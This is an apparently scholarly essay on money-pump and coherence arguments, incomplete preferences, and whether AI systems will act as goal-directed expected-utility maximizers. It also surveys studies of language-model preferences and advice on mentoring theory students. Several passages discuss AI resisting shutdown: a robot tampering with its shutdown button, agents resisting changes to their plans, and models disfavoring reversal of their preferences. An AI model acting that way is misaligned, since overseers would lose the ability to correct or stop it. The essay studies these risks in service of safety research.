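John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, John and David hold a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy. In the other, they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes they keep what they have, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. Now suppose that, before they know which situation will arise, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. The chance of anchovy is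 still a half, but the other half is now pepperoni instead of mushroom.

If the situations aren't equally likely, the deal might leave one of them worse off. When the offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as the offer of anchovy, giving up his veto outright lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if he agrees to give it up with a probability of one third, the chance of anchovy stays the same and both averages rise by 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. The deals stop only when no gaps of this kind remain, and a system without such gaps behaves like a utility maximizer. They present this as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points, including the assumption that John and David agree about which offers are likely.

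Thornley replied that the argument assumes the veto rule. An agent with several utility functions could instead follow what he calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

We can apply this to the pizza by treating David's and John's utilities as two scores belonging to one agent, which compares its plans before it knows which offer it will get.

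| Plan | Average by David's score | Average by John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |

The rule eliminates the plan of refusing both, because accepting both is better on each score. The agent can pick any of the other three plans, so it avoids the loss without signing a contract to complete its preferences.

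Wentworth answered that real agents don't know which trades they will be able to make, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley replied that an uncertain agent can treat each choice as a gamble and apply the same rule to gambles. An agent that is unaware a better option was available does lose out, but a loss it doesn't know about gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer or training process that can detect such losses might complete the agent's preferences, but points out that designers could also choose to leave them incomplete.

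He also showed that completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B without knowing what each choice leads to. Half the time, choosing B would let it get an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would let it get an improved B. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement on the option it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

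Wentworth pointed out that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively wants to keep the gaps in its preferences, and is at most indifferent to filling them. Thornley said this remained an issue and that he was still looking for a way round it.

### Whether the gaps survive repeated choices

Each of the three remaining plans in the pizza example matches a complete ranking. David alone would accept only anchovy, John alone would accept only pepperoni, and their contract requires accepting both. So once an agent that avoids losses has picked a plan, it may look as if it had complete preferences all along. Sami Petersen discusses this worry, which he calls trammelling, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023).

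He first proves that gaps in an agent's preferences needn't lead to losses. He calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never drifts into one or passes up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. He shows that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable whether they re-plan at every step or reason backwards from the end. For agents who re-plan, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent will do after it. The proof for agents who reason backwards doesn't need that assumption. Neither result requires transitive preferences, only the absence of cycles that include a strict preference.

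Petersen then argues that an agent that knows what choices it will face isn't trammelled. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but Petersen doesn't count it as trammelled because it chose the direction arbitrarily.

Unexpected offers are harder to handle. If Ella has given up the egg and the dollar for the album and someone unexpectedly offers her the egg alone, she has to keep the album to avoid exploitation, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen proves a limit on this constraint when the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many unexpected choices the agent faces, each class still has at least one option that the agent may choose freely over those from the other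 classes.

The assumption about classes is strong. Ella would presumably give up the egg for the album and ten million dollars, so her options don't divide this way. But a designer might be able to create a gap that no amount of money closes.

Wentworth still objected. He thinks safety depends on what the agent does, regardless of whether it could have chosen otherwise at the start. In his view, an agent that picks a plan at time zero and then acts as if its preferences were complete has merely done all its trammelling at once. Petersen replied that a safe design needs exactly this indifference at the start, and would add further rules about which plan to pick. He hadn't yet worked out formally how his rule would interact with those rules.

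### How strong the pressure is

All of this assumes that a capable AI system would have to avoid exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales questions that assumption in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), which Riley Harris summarizes. The usual argument for the assumption is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, that competition will eliminate the less capable ones, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent.

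Bales thinks avoiding exploitation has more drawbacks and less benefit than this suggests. Avoiding it in every possible situation is computationally intractable. There may also be a trade-off between handling complex information and choosing consistently, since animals tend to choose more consistently than people. And a system gains nothing by protecting itself against trades no one will offer it.

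A system immune to money pumps can still be exploited in ordinary ways. Someone who knows more about the stock market can take its money, however consistent its preferences are. A developer with limited resources might do better to teach the system about stocks than to make it immune to money pumps.

Bales allows that AI systems may come close to avoiding exploitation where it is likely, for example in dealings with people and other agents. A system that trades regularly would probably lose any circular preferences about the things it trades. It is much less clear that the same pressure would shape its preferences about everything else, as the argument for expected-utility maximization requires.

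Gustafsson doesn't have to answer any of this, because he holds that rational preferences mustn't lead to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely. But anyone forecasting what machines will do has to consider which situations those machines will meet.

### An agent that doesn't care when it is switched off

Thornley is interested in preference gaps because of the shutdown problem, which he defines as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarize his theorems on why this is difficult. An agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often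 have such a preference.

Thornley proposes giving the agent a preferential gap between any two outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, and ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time. Suppose a robot collects coins. If someone presses its shutdown button at noon, it will have three coins, and if no one does, it will run until evening and have eight. The chance of a press is one half, but the robot can spend one coin to tamper with the button and reduce that chance to one tenth.

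A robot that maximizes its expected number of coins tampers with the button, because it expects 6.5 coins if it tampers and 5.5 if it doesn't. A robot with gaps in its preferences considers each shutdown time separately. If it shuts down at noon, tampering leaves it with two coins instead of three, and if it runs until evening, with seven instead of eight. It doesn't mind shifting probability between noon and evening, so it would only lose a coin by tampering, and it leaves the button alone. It still prefers more coins to fewer, so it has a reason to do its job. The proposal also includes rules for choices between gambles. The gaps make these rules possible, and the rules produce most of the robot's good behaviour.

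The argument about pizza matters to people who work on safety because, if agents with gaps in their preferences lose out and tend to repair those gaps, a robot of this kind might complete its preferences and start to protect its shutdown button. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that hopes of this kind are in trouble if their argument holds. Petersen's results on classes are encouraging here, because a designer would make outcomes with different shutdown times impossible to compare.

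But Wentworth's objection also applies to the robot, which he worries would settle on one plan at the start, perhaps one in which no one presses the button, and then resist anyone who tried to change it. A robot that is merely indifferent to completing its preferences might also complete them by accident. In 2023 Thornley was still trying to work out whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, would make it hard to instil gaps in its preferences.

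Work on the design continued in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (July 2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (September 2025). Benavoli and colleagues would give up a different axiom, continuity, for which Gustafsson has only an argument that is almost a money pump. They propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no improvement in the task could make up for disobeying. The agent must also want shutdown only when the person has asked for it, which they say is simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

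Benavoli and colleagues study incomplete preferences in the human rather than in the AI. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, usually without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose between answers she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a robot that assumes her preferences are complete. In their model, a robot always defers to a fully rational human, but it may not defer to one who seems irrational unless it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what she wants.

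## What calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer predicts

Suppose the money-pump arguments succeed, and a future AI system obeys all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. We can then represent the system as an expected-utility maximizer. We would need a further argument to show that it would steer the world towards some outcome and push aside whatever gets in its way, which is what people who worry about such systems usually imagine.

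In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah argued that the axioms can't establish that an agent is goal-directed, because every agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer and not every agent is goal-directed. "Goal-directed" has no agreed definition, but Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses the term for an agent that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

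### Every policy maximizes something

Take any policy that fixes one action for every situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. A complete history is a record of all the agent's observations and actions from beginning to end. Let H be the set of complete histories in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and define

U(h) = 1 if h is in H, and U(h) = 0 if it isn't.

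Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every history a deterministic policy could produce and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy has an expected utility of 1 whatever the environment does, and an agent that departs from it with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q, so the policy maximizes expected utility. A policy that acts at random also maximizes expected utility under a function built this way, though it ties with other policies.

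Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches its arm left or right, following a list of 1,000 moves chosen by coin toss. Let its utility function U equal 1 if every move it makes matches the list, and 0 otherwise. The robot is then a perfect expected-utility maximizer. Nobody can exploit it, because no trade would leave it worse off by U. Even taking its battery after 400 twitches would not lower its utility, since all 400 matched the list.

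Shah's own version gives the agent 1 point for each prescribed action, but a commenter noticed that this can favor departing from the list if the agent can be destroyed. Suppose the tenth twitch on the list tips the robot down the stairs and breaks it. Following the list earns 10 points, but changing that one twitch and following the rest earns 999. Scoring the whole history at once, as U does, avoids the problem.

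Another commenter worried that a twitching robot might gather resources so that it could go on twitching. That worry applies to a robot that wants to twitch as many times as possible, but not to one that simply twitches. The two might behave identically until someone tried to take them apart, when only the robot that wants more twitches would have a reason to resist. Both maximize expected utility, so knowing that a robot does so doesn't help us predict whether it will resist.

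Shah also asked what the axioms would add for a system that could predict the exact outcome of each of its actions. Independence and continuity are about gambles, and this system would face none. The axioms would then require only that it rank outcomes in a single order without cycles. That seems insufficient to make a machine dangerous, and the danger probably depends on which outcomes it ranks highly.

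### States of the world and whole histories

The construction works because U can depend on everything that has ever happened. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examined what happens if U can depend on less. Like Omohundro, he considered an agent that pays to travel in a circle, from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. If U can depend on whole histories, the agent may like round trips, so its travel is not evidence of incoherence.

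Suppose instead that utility depends only on where the agent is each day and adds up over time. Say a day in San Francisco is worth 5, a day in San Jose 3 and a day in Berkeley 4. Travelling in circles gives an average of 4 a day, but staying in San Francisco gives 5 and saves the fares. No other numbers would make circling better, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. So with this restriction on utility, maximizing expected utility does rule out some behaviour.

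The restriction is a bridging premise, and Ngo knew of no coherence theorem that requires it. It also excludes some sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't determine whether they have succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or following rules also care about how things come about.

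Ngo found a further difficulty with the restricted version. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we would normally call you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing. We have to ignore such differences to call anyone's behaviour incoherent, and no axiom specifies which ones to ignore. Gustafsson faced the same problem with Dan, who could claim that a cup of coffee he had needlessly paid for was not the cup he started with.

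Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, since everyone can see that goal-directedness is a matter of judgement. He later noted that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

### Which premise to add

The prediction gains some content if we assume that a system's utility function is simple. The twitching robot's function takes 1,000 bits to write down, one for each coin toss, while some functions that would give a machine a real aim are much shorter. Shah partly agrees. He would expect a system that contained an explicit utility function to have a fairly simple one and to be goal-directed most of the time. But some simple functions don't describe aims that anyone would worry about. "Always twitch left" is shorter than the rules of chess, and another of Shah's examples is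 an agent that always chooses the option labeled "A".

Training might also supply the premise. A more recent commenter on Shah's essay argued that any process that grades an AI system on later results will penalize strategies that run in circles, and so will eliminate an agent that liked circular histories for their own sake, much as evolution left animals with mostly non-circular desires. This is a good reason to expect fewer pointless loops in trained systems. But as someone else replied, it is an argument about training, and it fills the gap Shah pointed out. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and objects only to the claim that a theorem shows this. Turner's point about reward applies here too, since training that selects for results may produce habits that happen to get them.

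A reviewer of the essay thought Shah had misread the argument he was attacking. The reviewer took the argument to be that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it, so nobody needed to derive goals from rationality. This reading avoids Shah's objection because the theorem then describes ideal agents that already have goals. The reviewer also granted that the model is nearly empty without limits on the utility function, and took this as a reason to look for better mathematical assumptions.

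### A pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that an expected-utility maximizer could produce any sequence of behaviour, but thinks Shah's argument shows only what is logically possible. To forecast how AI systems will behave, we need to know which behaviour is likely, and she thinks that depends on what happens inside them.

In one of her examples, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership whose morning classes it can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this series of purchases. But suppose the program actually prefers having a membership to not having one, better memberships to worse ones, and more money to less, and weighs these things differently in each comparison.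 Then it is wasting money by its own standards. The program and its makers both have a reason to fix this, and programs without the fault have an advantage over it.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we'd expect the second to drive off eventually.

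Grace expects pressure for coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average. When a creature that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones repairs its preferences, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to end up devoted to one exact sequence of trades. It will also stop wasting balls, and so will pursue what it wants more effectively.

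She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

Shah replied that this argument assumes the agent already cares about something. He had been disputing the idea that a system must care about things merely because it is very intelligent, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace suggested distinguishing between having goals weakly and having them strongly. They then largely agreed that coherence could strengthen weak goals, but that it was unclear by how much.

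Ngo was less satisfied, because he thought Grace hadn't explained what a preference inside an agent is. He compared utility to the "health points" in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but those theorems wouldn't help anyone understand a liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem showing doctors should ration care as if each patient had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it could help with rationing, but he expected it to go badly if engineers used it to design artificial livers. He thinks people who reason about the design of AI systems in terms of utilities are making the same mistake.

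### Asking language models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing AI systems have preferences of the kind Grace had in mind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled each model's answers into a probability that it prefers outcome x to outcome y.

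The researchers then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and chose the numbers so that the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

came as close as possible to the observed probabilities. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, a parrot 0.4 and $10 a mean of −0.3, all with variances of 0.5. The formula then implies that the model picks the kayak over the parrot 73 per cent of the time, the parrot over the $10 76 per cent of the time, and the kayak over the $10 90 per cent of the time.

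Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, this one can fail to fit. Each outcome must keep the same mean and variance in every comparison, so 1,000 numbers have to describe the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes. A function that could depend on the whole question would fit any set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on answers they hadn't used to produce it, and it was more accurate for larger models.

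They measured transitivity by sampling groups of three outcomes and calculating how often the preferences formed a cycle. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Choosing the winner of each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so these models' preferences are far from arbitrary.

Part of the fall in cycles may come from models answering each question more consistently, though. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the kayak over the parrot, a 60 per cent chance of choosing the parrot over the $10, and a 70 per cent chance of choosing the kayak over the $10. If we sample one answer for each pair, we get a cycle 22 per cent of the time. If these chances rise to 90, 90 and 95 per cent, we get a cycle only 5 per cent of the time, although the model's ranking hasn't changed.

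The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' decisiveness and their consistency across different versions of a question as proxies for completeness, and both increased with model size. But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" also can't reply that it is unable to compare them. One could look for preference gaps like Ella's between the egg and the album by adding $10 to one of two outcomes that a model chooses equally often and checking whether that breaks the tie.

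To test for expected utility, the researchers asked models about gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 or else nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in larger models. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. In that second test, the correlation between the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68.

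I think this is the more impressive result, because a ranking alone doesn't determine how an agent should value gambles.

Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes in the same order as 0, 1 and 10, but an expected-utility maximizer would prefer an even chance of the best and worst outcomes to the middle one only with the second set. The formula estimates the spacing between utilities from how often a model's answers vary, and the researchers could have found that the models' choices between gambles implied a different spacing.

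They also tested whether models value some states as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, each of two starting states led to a good or a bad ending with a stated probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of the good ending from one and 20 per cent from the other. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

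Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, they assigned lower utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. The larger models also disfavored having their strongest preferences reversed, but the researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

### What a good fit can show

A program that always picks the description with fewer letters makes transitive choices, and a utility function equal to minus the number of letters predicts all of them, but the program isn't trying to bring about a world of short descriptions. It would probably fail the tests with gambles, because the length of a description has nothing to do with probabilities. So those tests give some reason to think that the language models respond to what the outcomes mean, but they don't show whether a model would do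 anything to bring those outcomes about.

Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that the order of the options in several cases affected the answer more than the options did. Suppose a model chooses the kayak every time it comes first and 20 per cent of the time it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 60 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for the kayak. A defender replied that order is one more source of the variation that the formula allows for. This reasonably defends the averages, but the formula treats the variation as random, and anyone who knows the order can predict this model's answers much better than the fitted utilities do.

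*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains why a utility function is so easy to find in a single answer. A language model gives each possible reply a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If it has to reply with one token (a word or piece of a word), and the scores for "A" and "B" are a and b, it picks "A" with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This is the formula that the economist Daniel McFadden used in 1972 for people who choose by utility with some randomness. For any one question, we can therefore call the scores utilities, whatever produced them. Calling them utilities predicts something only if an option keeps its score when we move it or change the alternatives. The researchers found that models were coherent about economic content, but sensitive to an option's position and to the other options offered.

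*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities again predicted most of the held-out choices, 94.4 per cent on average and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. The paper then uses the rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

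Asking a model for amounts tests its consistency more strictly than asking it to choose. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate amounts such as what a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the results on the models' own. But a model can rank a direct flight above an indirect one every time and still value the difference at $80 in one answer and $200 in the next, which forced choices between the two flights would never reveal.

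The same problem affects the estimate in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate from curves they fitted for each country, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. The model never gave the figure itself. If both curves have a slope of 1, a difference of 2.3 in utility changes the rate by a factor of ten, and a difference of 0.7 changes it by a factor of two, so small errors in the utilities can change the rate a great deal.

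Some researchers expect more intelligent systems to become less coherent, a "hot mess" instead of a single-minded pursuer of goals. One commenter objected that their idea of coherence favours simple reactions to a stimulus, since one of their charts put a thermostat among the most coherent things. Falling coherence in that sense is compatible with the rising transitivity that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

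A model's actions are better evidence of its goals than its stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues moved towards this kind of evidence by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but the choices were hypothetical. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, a study that compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices found only moderate coherence. In the paper's own experiments with agents, different models behaved differently, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that the stated utilities of larger models converge.

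*AI Revealed Preferences* also reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by offering them outcomes they preferred, but the incentives had no reliable effect. An agent with those outcomes as goals should have worked harder to get them, unless it was already doing its best or didn't believe the offer.

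## How mentors teach the step from assumptions to the world

Tests on today's language models don't settle how a theorem applies to systems that nobody has built. Newcomers to theoretical alignment research have to judge this without experiments to correct them, and they mostly learn how from more experienced researchers. Suppose a student, Fay, shows her supervisor a correct proof that most reward functions lead an agent that maximizes average reward to avoid shutdown. Underneath it she has written "so advanced AI will resist being switched off". Her supervisor has to teach her to question whether that conclusion follows from the proof.

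### What mentors have put in writing

MATS, a programme that places newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, describes on its website a project on heuristic arguments, which can estimate a quantity from how it arises instead of by random sampling. The requirements in MATS's *Stream overview* include "mathematical maturity" and being good at communicating about technical topics. In MATS's *George Robinson*, the mentor says he prefers fellows who can do productive research without formal problem statements. He lets them try a few problems and expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week. An older page, MATS's *Agent Foundations*, introduces a project with Vanessa Kosoy, who aims to formalize general intelligence and value alignment using learning theory.

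Robinson's preference is relevant to Fay. Students who write down the formal problem themselves, instead of receiving it with someone else's hypotheses, must choose the hypotheses and so have to ask what they are true of.

But programmes write these descriptions for applicants, and they don't record what a mentor says to a student whose proof is right and whose conclusion isn't. Public records of such conversations are rare. In 2019 Kosoy and Rohin Shah, as fellow researchers rather than supervisors, showed Turner that an early theorem didn't mean what he had said it meant, and Ngo did something similar when he argued with Turner about optimal policies. In a long transcribed chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky at times acts more like a supervisor, trying to teach Ngo how he thinks about utility and correcting his wording.

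The usual argument for having a mentor is that textbooks have room to warn against only the most common mistakes, and recognizing a mistake in your own work takes practice. A mentor can point it out when it happens. This is plausible, but no study seems to have measured whether supervision improves people's judgement about what a theorem implies. The five exercises below also seem to be untested. They combine things researchers have recommended or done in print, and don't come from a syllabus.

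### Replace the loaded words with letters

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, advises researchers to use "neutral, descriptive terms". His main example is "reward". He thinks people would worry less about systems tampering with their own reward counter if nobody had called the signal a reward, because the word suggests something desirable. "Reward hacking" causes a similar confusion because it has two meanings. OpenAI's simulated boat went in circles because training directly reinforced circling, but the shared name makes the boat look like evidence that future systems will decide to pursue their reward signal.

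Fay's supervisor asks her to rewrite her result without any word that has an everyday meaning. She writes:

*Let X be one of the states in which the process can stay forever, and suppose there is at least one other. Then, in every orbit, at least as many members favour some other ending over X as favour X over all the others.*

This version contains no machine, no switch, and nobody who wants to use the switch. If Fay wants X to stand for the shutdown of an AI system, she has to argue for that interpretation.

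Yudkowsky's slides *AI Alignment* include the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function". In neutral terms, if a ranking of gambles has four listed properties, there is a function u whose probability-weighted averages produce the same ranking. The word "coherent" suggests that anyone whose ranking lacks one of the properties is muddled. But Ella's ranking lacks one because she can't compare her Fabergé egg with her wedding album, and she isn't muddled.

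Once a letter has replaced the word "power", Fay can also ask what other quantities might have been called "power". In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare POWER with one such quantity, "empowerment". When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations an agent could bring about in a given number of steps.

Suppose that two towns each have two cafés for lunch and two restaurants for dinner. In the first town, each café is near a different restaurant, and you can only reach the one nearby. In the second, you can reach either restaurant from either café. Empowerment is the same in both towns, because you could be in two places at lunch and two at dinner. Now suppose each place gives you an independent amount of pleasure, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best available day is worth 1.23 on average in the first town and 1.33 in the second, where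 you can choose lunch and dinner separately. POWER is an average of best values, so it is higher in the second town. Someone who claims that AI systems will seek power therefore has to say which quantity they mean.

Replacing a theorem's words with letters catches only the mistakes that come from the words. Euclid's theorem about triangles is false on a globe even when it is stated in letters. Words also help people find theorems. Turner and colleagues started from a philosophical idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they probably wouldn't have looked for a theorem about Q. So the switch to letters should come after the proof.

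### Mark each hypothesis

Next, Fay lists the theorem's assumptions and marks each one true, false or untested for a particular system. "Advanced AI" is too vague for this, so she chooses an AI agent that works on a company's computers.

| Hypothesis | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many states | True of the computers | Their memory is finite |
| The agent sees the whole state | False | It reads a few files at a time |
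| The agent's policy is optimal | False | It makes avoidable mistakes |
| The agent cares only about its long-run average reward | Untested | It may give distant outcomes no weight at all |
| "Off" is permanent | True of deletion, false of a pause | Operators restart paused systems |
| The agent could stay in some other state forever, with certainty | Untested | It depends on how much detail the states include |

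The row about permanence in Fay's table is duller than the one about optimality, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to start with it in his conversation with Ngo. His "Law of Earlier Failure" is that people usually fail at some boring point before they reach the part of the problem they enjoy thinking about. For example, a company that plans for a million users may never hire enough programmers to build its app. Permanence matters because the result about endings doesn't apply if "off" means a pause until Monday.

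A false hypothesis doesn't settle the question either, because the proof may not need it. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability, so Fay can replace the optimality row with "changing the parameters redirects the agent", which she marks as untested. A hypothesis can also be nearly true, and whether that is enough depends on the conclusion. Making the two buttons in the earlier example slightly unreliable hardly changed a random agent's choices, but it reversed the majority in one orbit.

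Some researchers publish lists like Fay's. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark argues that human power to override an AI system lowers the value that a goal-directed agent can expect from its goal. He states four assumptions before the calculations start. His argument depends on two of them: that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence. The third is a simplification he could relax, and the fourth, which sets a zero point for utility, is a convention. He adds that his argument doesn't cover an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences, like the one in Thornley's shutdown proposal. A reader interested in that proposal can therefore see which assumption to examine.

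The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several claims that people tend to accept or reject together. Its author thinks researchers' opinions on these claims are correlated but that the arguments connecting them are "somewhat tenuous". The list leaves out the claim that everyone's values would converge on about the same thing, because it has no bearing on whether utility functions are relevant. Fay could make the same kind of separation, since she might believe that AI systems will have goals without believing that they will maximize expected utility.

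The marks are only as reliable as the knowledge of the person making them. A student can also start marking everything false without thinking, since no real system satisfies an idealized hypothesis exactly.

### Look for an absurd case

Fay's supervisor then asks for a case where every hypothesis holds but her informal conclusion is silly. Turner and colleagues give several such cases themselves.

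One example is a robot in a room with a vase. The paper's result about keeping options open suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. Leaving the vase alone counts as seeking POWER under the paper's definition, so the informal claim "an agent that seeks POWER is a threat to us" can't follow from the definition alone.

Another case uses the same corollary as Fay's result. Suppose a robot can stand still forever in any of 99 spots in a room, including its exact centre, or shut itself down permanently, and that the rewards for these 100 endings are independent and have the same distribution. The robot's best ending is something other than shutdown 99 per cent of the time, and something other than the centre 99 per cent of the time. Nobody would conclude from this that robots have a drive to avoid the centres of rooms.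 The corollary gives the same figure for any single ending compared with the rest. As the paper points out, a robot can cross the centre on its way somewhere else but can't leave shutdown. However, the 99 per cent comes from the number of endings, not from that difference.

The third case concerns what an agent knows. The paper gives the example of a lottery, where some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Suppose the left-hand room has two labelled buttons, each leading to a different outcome. The right-hand room has a keypad with a billion codes. One code leads to a third outcome, another to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the right-hand room has a POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand room has 2/3. But someone who doesn't know the codes can reliably get only one outcome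 on the right, worth 1/2 on average, and would do better on the left.

Turner and colleagues respond by defining a version of POWER that depends on the best policy the agent knows about and rises as the agent learns. At a starting point from which the agent can enter either room, this version is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows every outcome except the two behind the secret codes, and 5/6 for one that knows all five.

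An absurd case shows only that the informal conclusion does not hold universally. A defender can usually exclude the case by adding a condition, and the exercise is useful because it gets that condition written down. Thorstad's Dreamland and the utility function that any policy maximizes both work this way. But a clever student can find an absurd case for any useful model, and may mistakenly conclude that this refutes the model.

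### Write the premise down and say what would refute it

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed about one such premise while discussing Yudkowsky's old forecasts. Yudkowsky had argued that AI could become very powerful by repeatedly improving itself, but researchers instead made rapid progress by training networks with enormous computing power. He calls his original reasoning a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. Ngo answered that the forecast also had an implicit premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that this premise made the whole argument incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said that learning to say such premises out loud was an important lesson. He gave this as one reason he had asked for careful changes to phrases such as "will happen" in Ngo's summaries of their conversation.

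Fay's first bridging premise is "AI systems will be like the agents in the theorem", which can't be refuted because "like" is too vague. A better premise is that training will produce systems that choose actions by predicting their results, and that these systems' goals will be spread widely enough over the possible endings that few of the systems will favour shutdown.

For the first part, she can start from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They describe a network as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They take no firm stance on how much existing networks do this, and claim only that such planning will become much more extensive. They then explicitly assume that more capable systems learn some goals with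 a broad scope.

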